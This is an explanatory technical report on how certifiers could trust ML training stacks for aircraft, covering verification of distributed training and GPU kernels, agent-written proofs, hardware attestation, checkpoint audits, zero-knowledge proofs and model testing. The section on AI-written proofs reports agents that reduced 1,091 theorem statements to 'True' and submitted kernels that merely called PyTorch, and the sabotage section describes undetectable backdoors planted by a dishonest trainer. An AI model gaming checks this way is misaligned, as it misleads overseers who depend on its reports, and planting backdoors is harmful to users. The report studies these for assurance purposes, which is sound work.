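The plan gives GPU 0 the first m columns of A and the first m rows of B, and gives GPU 1 the rest.

1. GPU 0 adds up the first m products in each entry, and GPU 1 adds up the other n − m.
2. The GPUs then perform an all-reduce, a communication step that adds their results and sends the total to both.
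3. Addition of real numbers is associative, so grouping the products in this way does not change the total. Both GPUs therefore hold AB.

If a bug left out the all-reduce, GPU 0 would hold only the first m products of each sum, and the proof would fail.

The third step is not valid in floating point. Suppose a row of A is (100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000, 1) and a column of B is all ones. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing, so the results are as follows:

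| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 + 1 | 2 |
| One GPU, adding from left to right | ((100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000) + 1 | 1 |
| Two GPUs, with two products each | (100,000,000 + 1) + (−100,000,000 + 1) | 0 |

One could still use the worst-case formula for rounding errors to prove a weaker statement, that both computed results are within about 48 of the exact one. This bound is correct but useless when the answer is 2, although it would be tight if the products all had the same sign.

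Because TrainVerify's proofs use exact arithmetic over real numbers, it needs no tolerance for rounding, unlike TTrace. It can therefore detect small algebraic errors that such a tolerance would hide. It should catch errors like the clipping bug in BLOOM's training, provided the plan includes the clipping.

TrainVerify verified the training plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion weights and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, taking up to half a day for the largest models. It divides each graph into stages and verifies each stage separately. It also shrinks the arrays, relying on a proof that what holds for the smaller arrays also holds at full size.

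TrainVerify uses the developers' single-device program as the specification, so it would not find a mistake that the program shares with the distributed version. The gradient accumulation error in the Transformers library could be such a mistake. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) extends the idea by comparing a model's implementations in different frameworks, which could expose some of these mistakes if the other framework does not repeat them.

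Lu and colleagues considered proving the whole training stack correct but judged it impractical, because the stack contains many compilers, kernel libraries and communication programs that run on top of opaque vendor code.

### GPU kernels

Researchers have been verifying GPU kernels since at least 2012, when GPUVerify appeared. It checks for data races, in which two threads access the same memory in no fixed order and at least one writes to it. It also checks that threads wait for each other properly, but not that the kernel computes the right function. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes Volta, which can prove that two kernels compute the same function and works on convolutions, matrix products and attention.

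Newer kernels are harder to verify because they load data while they calculate. One group of threads may fetch the next piece of a matrix while the matrix units are still working on the current one. If the programmer omits a wait, whether the kernel gives the right answer may depend on which operation finishes first. Tests can easily miss this error. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) reports one in a kernel from the FlashMLA library. The kernel passed all 1,534 test cases, but failed 637 of them when the researchers added a delay at one point.

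SentryWard takes a kernel in PTX, NVIDIA's intermediate code, and a fixed set of array sizes. It first tries to prove that every possible timing gives the same result, then compares that result with a reference. Wu and colleagues tried it on 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers:

| Outcome | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Verified | 105 |
| Possible fault in timing or memory use | 64 |
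| Unsupported, because the control flow depends on the data | 17 |
| Result differs from the reference on some inputs | 2 |
| Ran out of time or memory | 1 |

Successful verifications took a median of 14.9 seconds per kernel. Some of the 64 warnings describe kernels that do not fail in practice, but developers have confirmed and fixed problems in several libraries, including CUTLASS. One fault was in a PyTorch 2.8 kernel that computes the gradient of a loss function. One thread could store an entry of the gradient while another was scaling it, which could leave the entry unscaled. An aircraft would never run this kernel, but a wrong gradient could still affect the weights. PyTorch's developers had already fixed the fault independently in version 2.9.

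For 180 of the configurations, the specification was a PyTorch implementation of the same function. SentryWard compares the two over real numbers, so the proof again does not cover rounding. The researchers based their model of PTX on their own reading of NVIDIA's documentation.

The proof also doesn't cover the translation from PTX into the chip's instructions. SentryWard found a missing wait in one CUTLASS kernel, but the kernel worked correctly because NVIDIA's closed compiler in CUDA 13.2 inserts that wait. The compiler could also mistranslate a PTX kernel that someone had proved correct.

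### Proofs written by AI

AI agents now write long proofs about real software. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to prove the correctness of xv6, a Unix-like operating-system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including developing a new proof framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. The proof covers the compiled binary, so nobody has to trust the C compiler. Unlike seL4, xv6 was not designed to be verified, and the work exposed 11 bugs in it.

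Wang and colleagues used agents to move CompCert's proof from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. One expert directed the agents, and only three of 1,071 human messages gave technical direction.

In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) had Claude agents write GPU kernels and prove them correct for all 100 tasks in the first level of KernelBench, a set of PyTorch operations used to test AI programmers. The agents worked in Kuiper, a language for verified GPU programs that produces CUDA code.

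| Work | What the agents proved | Who wrote the specification | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | xv6, including its disk and serial-port drivers | The researchers, with help from agents. RISC-V International supplied the processor model | Whether the system always responds, and whether data leaks between programs |
| Wang and colleagues | The core of the CompCert compiler | CompCert's developers. Agents translated it into Lean | The parser, assembler and linker |
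| Martínez and Sorensen | 100 GPU kernels | Agents, with human review | The size of rounding errors, NVIDIA's compiler, and a few technical steps that the researchers assumed |

The agents made mistakes that the checker could not catch. In the CompCert project, the first audit found that agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove, and the software had compiled without errors. In the KernelBench project, some agents submitted programs that just called PyTorch, until Martínez and Sorensen banned this.

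The same researchers show why the tests for AI-written kernels are weak. One task applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, to rows of 393,216 numbers. The correct outputs are all below 0.00001, but the test allows errors of up to 0.0001, so a kernel that outputs only zeros passes.

*ProofWright*, another system that uses AI agents, checks CUDA kernels after an AI has written them. It proved memory and thread safety for 74% of the kernels for the same tasks, taking about three minutes per kernel. Martínez and Sorensen put the share with a full proof of equivalence at 14%.

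### Would cheap proofs remove the problem?

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort that proofs require. AI is quickly reducing that effort, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that several established tests of formal reasoning are close to saturation. The training stack is mostly software, so agents could prove it correct layer by layer, and some people may hope that certifiers will soon be able to stop worrying about it.

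Scale is still a problem for a whole framework. At the xv6 project's rate, the same team would need about 105 years for 2.5 million lines, although many agents could work in parallel and future ones will probably be faster. But a small image network uses only a few operations, and the KernelBench tasks already include convolution, pooling, ReLU and matrix products. A company could plausibly have agents prove that the missing gradient kernels and a short training program are correct. Whether that would satisfy a certifier depends on four assumptions.

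#### A specification exists

Single operations have good specifications because their mathematical formulas are short, but rounding is harder to specify. In a KernelBench task that multiplies a matrix by a vector, a textbook kernel that adds the products from left to right differed from PyTorch by up to 53.5, on outputs of around 1. When Martínez and Sorensen switched to a more careful way of adding, the difference fell to about 0.03. Both kernels meet the same Kuiper specification, which requires the right formula but sets no limit on the rounding error, so a safety-critical project would need to add one.

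A whole framework has no comparable specification. A short theorem can also be incomplete. Lean (2026) gives the example of a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem. For training, people would have to review the formula for the loss, the order of the data, the update rule and the conventions for gradients at points such as zero, because agents cannot settle what the developers intended. This is much less work than reviewing PyTorch.

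#### Closed layers can be modelled

The xv6 proof avoids trusting a compiler because RISC-V International publishes a precise model of the processor's instructions. NVIDIA publishes no such model, so a similar proof for its GPUs would need a model that outsiders had inferred by experiment, like MMA-Sim's model of the matrix units. The proof would then be only as reliable as those experiments. AMD's GPUs look more promising for such a proof because they are better documented.

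Proving a driver correct would also require a model of the device. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote models of a disk controller and a serial port, which are far simpler devices than a GPU that runs secret firmware. A company can replace cuDNN with kernels it has proved correct, but it can't replace NVIDIA's firmware.

#### Proofs keep up with releases

Verified training stacks are becoming easier to maintain. Lu and colleagues worried that new techniques would appear too quickly for anyone to keep one up to date, but automatic tools such as SentryWard can check each new version in seconds or minutes, and agents can repair proofs that people once maintained by hand. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra spent 24 hours trying to improve the Lean version of CompCert and produced 106 variants that passed a full build of the compiler and its proofs. Programs compiled with the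 best variant ran 11.7% faster than those compiled with the original CompCert, and the main theorem remained intact. A certification project usually freezes its software anyway, so it would need new proofs only when it chose to upgrade.

#### The chip obeys its model

The hardware model that a proof assumes may be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug even in the official RISC-V model. *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation* (Lee, 2026) notes that researchers who prove properties of GPU programs typically assume a model of the GPU without proving that any hardware matches it.

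Lee's thesis presents a small research GPU, Mangrove, with a proof that its circuit design follows its instruction set. Lee also proved that a 22-instruction program for adding two lists of numbers is correct, so the proofs connect the program to the circuit design without a gap. The GPU runs on an FPGA at 125 MHz, about half the speed of Vortex, the open-source design on which Lee based Mangrove's instruction set.

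Even a complete proof of a commercial GPU's design would not cover defects in individual chips. The 13 faulty GPUs at ByteDance had the same design as healthy ones, and a kernel that had been proved correct could still have computed wrong gradients on them. A team with proofs for every layer would still need evidence from the training run.

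## Showing that a training run was carried out as stated

A proof about a training stack is useful only if that stack was the one used for the training run. A company with its own machines can check what it installed, but a company that rents machines receives weights from hardware it has never seen. Cima and colleagues raised this as their third concern in 2021.

A developer might want to make three separate claims about a run:

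- The machine loaded the named software, such as a particular version of PyTorch and of the driver.
- The machine performed the stated computation, with the stated data, settings and number of steps, and without errors.
- The stated computation was the right one for training this network.

A GPU with a defective multiplier can load the right software and still miscalculate. If a kernel always skips three of 900 image positions, a GPU that works properly will carry out the stated computation, but that computation is wrong.

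How much a company must take on trust also depends on what it rents. On a rented virtual machine, the company installs the framework and training program itself and relies on the provider for the hardware, the firmware and the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine among several customers. With a managed training service, the provider runs everything. Most of the research assumes a dishonest provider who skips steps to save money or plants a backdoor. A certifier probably has more reason to worry about accidents, such as an unannounced driver update or a faulty GPU.

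### Records and signed builds

The easiest evidence to produce is a list of everything installed on the machine, with a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. EASA already expects applicants to identify the training environment, and hashes do this more precisely than version numbers. If the publisher has also signed the hash with a private key, anyone can check that the file is the one the publisher released.

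This adds almost no overhead and works for a model of any size. But the machine being checked writes its own record, so someone who controls the hypervisor could load different software and report the expected hashes. A signature also cannot show that a binary matches its source code, a gap that Thompson's compiler attack exploited.

### Attestation by the hardware

In remote attestation, the hardware reports what the machine has loaded. Intel's TDX technology runs a virtual machine in encrypted memory that the provider's operating system and hypervisor cannot read or alter. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the GPU. Based on the description in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a training run would start like this:

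1. The provider starts the protected virtual machine, and the processor hashes the software loaded at launch and signs the result.
2. The GPU starts in its confidential mode and signs a report on its own state.
3. The customer checks both signatures and compares the hashes with the expected ones.
4. The GPU releases the keys for the session only after these checks succeed. The customer can then send the data and begin training.

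The customer has to include PyTorch and the training program in what the processor hashes, or have the hashed software check them before loading them.

The provider never holds the keys that encrypt the memory. The signatures on the reports lead back to the manufacturers, so the customer relies less on the cloud company and more on Intel and NVIDIA. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses attestation to certify properties of large models, has to assume that the processor and the H100 GPU work as described. An H100's report covers its start-up code and firmware, among other things. The report can show that the firmware is the version NVIDIA released, but not what the firmware does.

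Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, warn that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, finds that keeping the system compatible with existing software made it more complex and its guarantees harder to reason about.

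Training on several GPUs adds another gap. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor the NVLink connections between GPUs, while the newer Blackwell generation encrypts both. But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer renting part of a larger Blackwell system still cannot verify the software that manages those connections, its configuration or the routing tables. GPUs exchange gradients over these connections, so the gap matters more for a large run than for a small detector trained on one GPU.

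The slowdown is probably modest for a small network. *The Serialized Bridge* summarizes experience with Hopper GPUs as showing that compute-heavy inference runs at close to normal speed, while data transfers slow down more. Training may behave similarly if the images stay in GPU memory, but those measurements do not cover training.

Attestation gives good evidence that the machine loaded the named software and makes it harder for the provider to interfere with the run. It cannot show that the arithmetic was right, because a GPU with a defective circuit can have the same firmware as a working one and sign the same report. The faulty GPUs that ByteDance found during training would presumably have passed attestation.

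### Saving checkpoints for an auditor

To check the computation itself, an auditor can repeat some of it. Jia and colleagues proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer regularly saves the weights, along with a record of the data used between one save and the next. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), which suggests a regulator as a possible auditor, gives the condition for a valid log:

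d(wᵢ₊₁, g(wᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here wᵢ and wᵢ₊₁ are two successive sets of saved weights, xᵢ is the data used between them, and g is the training procedure. The auditor reruns g and measures the distance d between the result and wᵢ₊₁. The tolerance ε allows for rounding differences between machines.

The tolerance turned out to be a serious weakness. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers could use it to forge logs. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck* that producing a forged log can take fewer resources than honest training. A company that trusts its provider has little reason to fear forgery, but a loose tolerance can also hide small hardware errors.

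Deterministic training removes the need for a tolerance. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe an audit in which repeated training steps must match the originals bit for bit. They fine-tuned language models with 7 to 14 billion weights using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. All 2,100 steps repeated in their tests matched exactly. Recording a run for the audit slowed training of the 7-billion-weight models by 13% to 50%, almost entirely because of the deterministic kernels. The auditor also needed the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer.

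A checkpoint has to include more than the weights. Xia and colleagues also save the optimizer's running averages, the random number generator's state and the position in the training data. For a network with 100 million weights trained with Adam in 32-bit numbers, each checkpoint takes up about 1.2 GB, and 200 take up about 240 GB.

#### The odds of catching one bad interval

Suppose that a run has n = 200 intervals between checkpoints, and a GPU fault spoils one of them. An auditor chooses k = 10 intervals at random and repeats each from its saved starting point. Every interval has the same chance of being chosen, so

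P(catching the bad interval) = k/n = 10/200 = 5%

The audit takes about 5% of the computing time of the original run and gives the auditor a 5% chance of detection. For a 90% chance, the auditor would have to repeat 180 intervals, which is nearly the whole run.

The bad interval affects all the later weights, but this does not help the auditor. Xia and colleagues explain that later steps can be calculated correctly from the wrong starting weights, so those intervals pass.

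The odds improve if more intervals are bad. With m bad intervals, the chance of choosing at least one is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k intervals from n. For ten intervals out of 200, this gives 23% if five are bad and 41% if ten are bad. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a provider who skips a large part of the work than a GPU that fails once. If a provider fabricated half of a run, five random checks would catch it about 97% of the time. The provider must hand over hashes of all the checkpoints before the auditor draws the sample, or it could do only the chosen intervals honestly.

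Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching altered steps by concentrating on steps with unusual changes in the loss or the weights. The 15% of steps that looked most unusual included 9 of the 15 in which they had quadrupled the step size, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the weight update. Many hardware faults leave the loss curve looking normal, so this method may not help much with them.

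Nguyen and colleagues repeat randomly chosen calculations from the submitted run and compare the run statistically with one that the auditor trains independently. On small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, the whole procedure took as much work as 1.5 to 2.3 retrainings, mostly for the auditor's own run. It wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. The statistical comparison could not distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine records, so the repeated calculations had to catch the fabricated runs.

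If the provider wants to keep the weights secret, the auditor can work inside protected hardware. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, note that large language models need more memory than one protected environment usually has, especially in training. In their system, AFTUNE, the provider trains on ordinary hardware and saves hashes. A protected CPU environment later repeats selected blocks of the training, each covering a few layers for a few steps. AFTUNE compares the results within a tolerance, so very small errors could still pass.

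### Two providers and a referee

Another approach is to have a second provider repeat the entire run. If the two get different weights, somebody has to decide which provider is wrong without training the network a third time. *Verde* describes an efficient way to do this:

1. The providers send the referee hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the last one on which they agree.
2. They repeat the disputed stretch with more frequent checkpoints until the referee finds the first training step with different results.
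3. They send hashes for every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
4. The referee checks that operation, recalculating it if necessary, and rejects the provider whose answer is wrong.

If each provider logs 100 checkpoints per round, it has to repeat only about 1% of the run to settle a dispute. The customer gets the correct result as long as at least one provider did the work correctly. If both made the same error, there would be no dispute to reveal it, and Verde's developers warn that two providers could suffer related faults if they use the same data centre.

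Honest providers also have to produce bit-for-bit identical results, even on different GPUs. Verde uses the RepOps library for this, which fixes the order of every addition. Training a language model with about a billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps than with PyTorch on an A100 GPU, and 374% longer on the older T4. The customer has to pay for at least two of these slower runs.

Srivastava and colleagues instead have the trainer and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. GPUs can still round differently when a result falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. In decimal terms, one GPU might get 0.12501 and round it to 0.13, while another gets 0.12499 and rounds it to 0.12. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

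The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for both ResNet-50 (an image network with 23 million weights) and GPT-2 (117 million weights). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. Even in the most compact version, the rounding records for ResNet-50 take up about 91 MB per step, and would take up about 7 TB for the full run of 100 passes through 50,000 small images. A dishonest trainer could choose some of the recorded roundings to steer the result, but Srivastava and colleagues think this leaves little room for manipulation.

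*OPEN-1B* is the largest recent example of a run that outsiders can repeat exactly. Its developers trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100 GPUs over 29.5 days, and published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Training was about five times slower than with optimised PyTorch, and calculating the hashes reduced the speed by a further 22%. One ordinary machine could not repeat the whole run in a reasonable time, so the developers want many volunteers to check different steps, and the run is fully audited only if somebody checks every step.

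For a small detector, a second provider can repeat the entire run, so the company doesn't need to rely on random samples.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can convince others that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The provider first commits to the weights so that it cannot change them later. It then expresses the calculation as equations over whole numbers and proves that they hold by answering random challenges, much as multiplying by a random vector can expose a wrong matrix product. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing, and checking a proof takes far less work than repeating the calculation.

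Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training substantially harder to prove than inference because training takes so long, often involves randomness and carries its state from step to step. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, handles long runs by chaining proofs. As *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains, each proof shows that the current step is correct and that the proof of the previous steps is valid. The proof therefore does not grow with every step.

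Later papers give different proving times for Kaizen. Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes per step for a simplified image network with 10 million weights, while Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report about 15 minutes. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving a million steps one after another would take more than 28 years.

Other systems are much faster on the tasks they cover. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses special proofs for ReLU and its gradient, and combines the proofs for different layers and steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL proves a training step in less than a second for a network with 10 million weights, so proving a million steps would take under 12 days. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduce the work by proving only LoRA fine-tuning.

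| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every step of training | Image network, 10 million weights | 15 to 22 minutes per step |
| zkDL | Training steps | 8 layers, 10 million weights | Under 1 second per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA fine-tuning steps | Language model with small added matrices | 16.8 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | The score of the finished model | Language model, 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

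The final proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* takes a laptop only 0.18 seconds to check. A certifier without GPUs could easily do that.

zkLLMPoT handles the largest model in the table because it does not prove anything about training. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves how well those weights perform on it. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques.

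These proofs usually describe whole-number arithmetic, but PyTorch normally trains with floating-point numbers. A proof of the whole-number calculation does not automatically apply to weights from an ordinary PyTorch run, so a company may have to change how it trains. The company also has to trust the cryptography and the people who translated training into equations.

### A perfectly documented run with a wrong gradient

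Suppose a company trains its runway-sign detector with the kernel that skips three image positions. The publisher has signed the software, and the hardware attests that it loaded the right files. A second provider repeats the run with the same software and gets the same weights, bit for bit. All this evidence is genuine, but the weights were still computed from an incorrect gradient.

The table compares this fault with two others.

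| Evidence | Provider installs a different PyTorch version | GPU miscalculates in one of 200 intervals | Kernel always gives a wrong gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation record | Detected if the record is honest | Missed | Missed |
| Hardware attestation | Detected if PyTorch is among the hashed software | Missed | Missed |
| Ten intervals repeated with the stated software | Detected if it changes the results of those intervals | 5% chance of detection | Missed |
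| Whole run repeated with the stated software | Detected if it changes the weights | Detected if it changes the weights | Missed |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Detected if it changes the results | Detected if it changes the results | Detected if the equations use the right gradient |

An auditor who repeated a step with a separately written program could still find the wrong gradient. The fault is in every interval, so the k/n rule no longer limits the auditor, and repeating one well-chosen step could be enough if the tolerance is tight.

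Good records are useful even if nobody notices such a fault during training. If NVIDIA announced a year later that one version of cuDNN calculated some gradients incorrectly, a company with reliable records could identify which of its models were trained with that version. If it had saved checkpoints, it could also repeat a few training steps with the corrected kernel to see how much the results change.

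### What EASA asks for

Hashes and repeated runs could help an applicant meet the training-environment and reproducibility objectives in EASA's concept paper, but those objectives do not require hardware attestation, an outside audit of checkpoints or a zero-knowledge proof. An applicant who wants credit for the training environment would have to persuade EASA that attestation or a repeated run should count.

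In response to their concern about cloud machines, Cima and colleagues suggest verifying the finished model's important properties on the aircraft's computer and keeping enough of a link to the training run to explain any differences between the two. They do not propose any of the methods described above.

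## Testing the trained model instead of trusting the stack

The suggestion that developers verify the finished model on the aircraft's computer rests on the main argument against worrying about the training stack. Training is a search for good weights, and an unreliable search does no harm if someone checks the result. If a faulty computer gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, multiplying them confirms the answer despite the fault.

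For a network in an aircraft, the argument needs five premises:

1. The check does not share faults with the training stack.
2. The tests are numerous enough to establish the failure rate that safety requires.
3. Errors in the stack affect the test results.
4. The test results also hold for the model in the aircraft.
5. Where tests fall short, a mathematical proof about the finished network can close the gap.

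In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) defend a strong version of this view. They treat the network as a black box, much as engineers do when they qualify hardware. They want developers to keep traceable records of at least the test data and everything needed to run the model, including its weights. They argue that these are enough to build and check the model, and that records of the training run are good practice but may matter less to a certifier. Durand and Dubois then worked at Xwing, which was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, and its team kept training records anyway. The team ran PyTorch in deterministic mode and saved the code, software versions and hardware configuration for every run.

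### Why the training process is irrelevant in theory

The mathematical basis for the argument is in EASA's *CoDANN II*, the report by Cima and colleagues, which calls the training process "in theory irrelevant" to performance guarantees. These guarantees limit the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average error on the data it has seen and its average error on new data. One classical bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

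gap ≤ √[(d × log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of examples, and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a network of this structure could fit. The bound does not depend on how the computer found the weights, because it covers every possible set of weights at once, including any that a faulty kernel might produce.

The bound is very weak because it covers so much. For a common type of network with W weights and L layers, d grows no faster than roughly W × L × log W. With a million weights and ten layers, that is about 140 million, ignoring constant factors. A team would need around 100 billion images to guarantee a gap below 10 percentage points.

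If the team fixes the weights before it sees the test results, a separate test set gives a much better guarantee, because the guarantee only has to cover that one set of weights.

Cima and colleagues add that a team may still want to use the training process in its safety case, for example by using a smoothly falling loss as a sanity check. But many silent errors leave the loss curve looking normal, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that the stack worked.

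### When the test runs on the training stack

Testing a model on the machines that trained it is convenient, and researchers often do it. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe a hypothetical Level D system that reads runway signs. They trained and tested its network with the same MATLAB toolboxes and ran the tests on a PC. They left out tests on aircraft hardware because these differ little from tests of conventional software. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but a real project that ran no other tests would be using the training stack to check itself.

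Whether this matters depends on which parts training and testing share. Testing does not use the backward pass, so a wrong gradient can damage the weights but cannot distort the test results.

Using the same forward pass for training and testing can hide an error if the weights have adapted to a faulty kernel and the aircraft's computer does the arithmetic correctly. If the aircraft used the same faulty kernel, the test would still give the right failure rate, because it would measure what the aircraft does. The test machine's forward pass therefore needs to match the aircraft's, but does not necessarily need to differ from the training machine's.

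The programs that prepare the data and score the results need to be independent. Suppose a scoring program counts a miss whenever the detector's confidence in a sign is below 0.7. On 10,000 images, the detector gives 100 signs a confidence below 0.7 and returns NaN, the code for an invalid number, for another 150. In standard floating-point arithmetic, the comparison "NaN < 0.7" is false, so the program does not count those 150 as misses. It reports a miss rate of 1%, when the true rate is 2.5% and the requirement allows only 2%. Moving the network to the aircraft's computer would not correct the error if the team kept the same scoring program. A second engineer could write an independent one in a day or so.

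### How many tests are enough

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A team that sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fail | Tests needed if one fails | Labelling time if none fail, at 30 seconds per image |
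|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 30,000 | 47,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 300,000 | 470,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | 30 million | 47 million | 250,000 hours |

A company could collect and label 300,000 images. Labelling 30 million would take one person about 140 years of full-time work, and someone would first have to take 30 million sufficiently different photographs.

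Xwing's figures show how quickly a project can reach these limits. In an illustrative hazard analysis, Durand and colleagues class missing a runway as a Level C failure and allow it once in 10,000 approaches. They allow some more serious failures only once in 10 million or once in a billion. Their test set contained 3,488 real images, so even a perfect score would only show a failure rate below about 1 in 1,160, more than eight times the allowed rate for missing a runway. The images also came from just nine flights, and images from the same flight are similar. If each flight counted as one test, nine successes would show only that the failure rate was below 28%.

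Their method, Bayesian safety validation, chooses simulated test cases that are likely to reveal where the detector starts to fail, rather than relying on counting images. It then fits a map of failures across conditions such as distance and angle of approach. In a demonstration that they deliberately stopped early, after 33 rounds, the estimated failure rate was 0.58%. They suggest that a team could respond by improving the model or using it only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit.

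This method needs far fewer tests because it assumes that similar conditions give similar results. That is plausible for fog or distance, but a fault in the training stack might, for example, affect only images with an unusual combination of pixel values, which could occur at any distance. The simulator also has to resemble reality, so Durand and colleagues propose checking selected cases in flight.

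Rare faults easily escape an ordinary test. If a fault affects one input in 100,000, the chance that none of 10,000 test images reveals it is

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

A camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce 100,000 in under three hours. One bad frame may do no harm if the next frame, a tenth of a second later, is correct. A fault that affects every picture of a particular sign is more dangerous.

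The team also has to account for the number of models it tries. If it tests 20 candidates on the same n images and keeps one that had no failures, the upper bound on that model's failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 6/n, because with more candidates, a bad one is more likely to pass by luck. Durand and colleagues want a separate certification team to hold the test data and give the developers only the results.

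Testing measures the total failure rate, whatever the cause, so its limits are not specific to the training stack. If the requirement allows a detector to miss 2% of signs, a fault that adds 0.001% hardly matters. If a team can demonstrate the required failure rate by testing, it has also accounted for the stack's contribution. Otherwise it needs other evidence, and if that evidence relies partly on training having been sound, the team has to justify trusting the stack.

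### Accidents and sabotage

Accidental errors don't depend on which images were chosen for testing, so they affect test images about as often as any others. Some are obvious, as when one defective machine produced models that got every question wrong. An error that affects only a rare group of images, such as frosted signs, is harder to find unless the team tests that group separately.

Training can produce behaviour that nobody intended, even when no one has tampered with it and the software and hardware have no faults. Cofer (2023), of Collins Aerospace, asked how a developer can show that training has not introduced any unintended behaviour, and presented this as an open problem for certifiers. Tests show only what the network does on the chosen inputs.

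Someone who tampers with the stack can choose an error that the tests will not trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can deliver a model with a hidden backdoor. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but someone with a secret key can change its answer by slightly altering an input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find such an altered input with any practical amount of testing. For some kinds of model, even access to the weights does not help.

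This does not contradict the 3/n rule, which assumes that the test images come from the same source as the images in service. An attacker breaks that assumption by choosing what the camera sees.

Hardware faults and programming mistakes are very unlikely to create such a backdoor by chance, so the result matters mainly to a company that trains on machines it does not control. That company cannot rule out sabotage by testing the model, however many images it uses. It would need evidence from the training run, such as a second provider repeating the run and getting a bit-for-bit identical result.

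### Moving the model to the aircraft

After training, engineers may round the weights to 8 bits, remove some of them and rewrite the model for the onboard computer. Cima and colleagues write f̂ for the trained model and T f̂ for the version used in flight, and describe two ways to obtain a performance guarantee for T f̂.

A team can establish the guarantee for f̂ on the training machines and then prove that the conversion preserves it. This needs a strict relation between the two versions, such as outputs within a small tolerance on every input. Cima and colleagues think it might be very hard to measure the effect of changing all the hardware and software at once. The alternative is to run T f̂ on the onboard computer and measure its average error there:

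E = (1/N) × Σ m(T f̂(x), f(x))

The sum runs over N examples, f(x) is the correct answer for example x, and m measures the distance between the two answers. With this approach, the team no longer has to show that the training GPUs carried out exactly the graph PyTorch declared, or analyse the conversion as rigorously.

The approach assumes that the onboard computer executes the network correctly, apart from rounding. Developers can support that assumption by following the ordinary aviation standards. Cima and colleagues also mention three drawbacks:

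- The onboard computer is not designed to process large data sets.
- Any theoretical bound has to apply to the converted type of model, and such a bound may not exist.
- The link between the flying model and its training becomes less direct.

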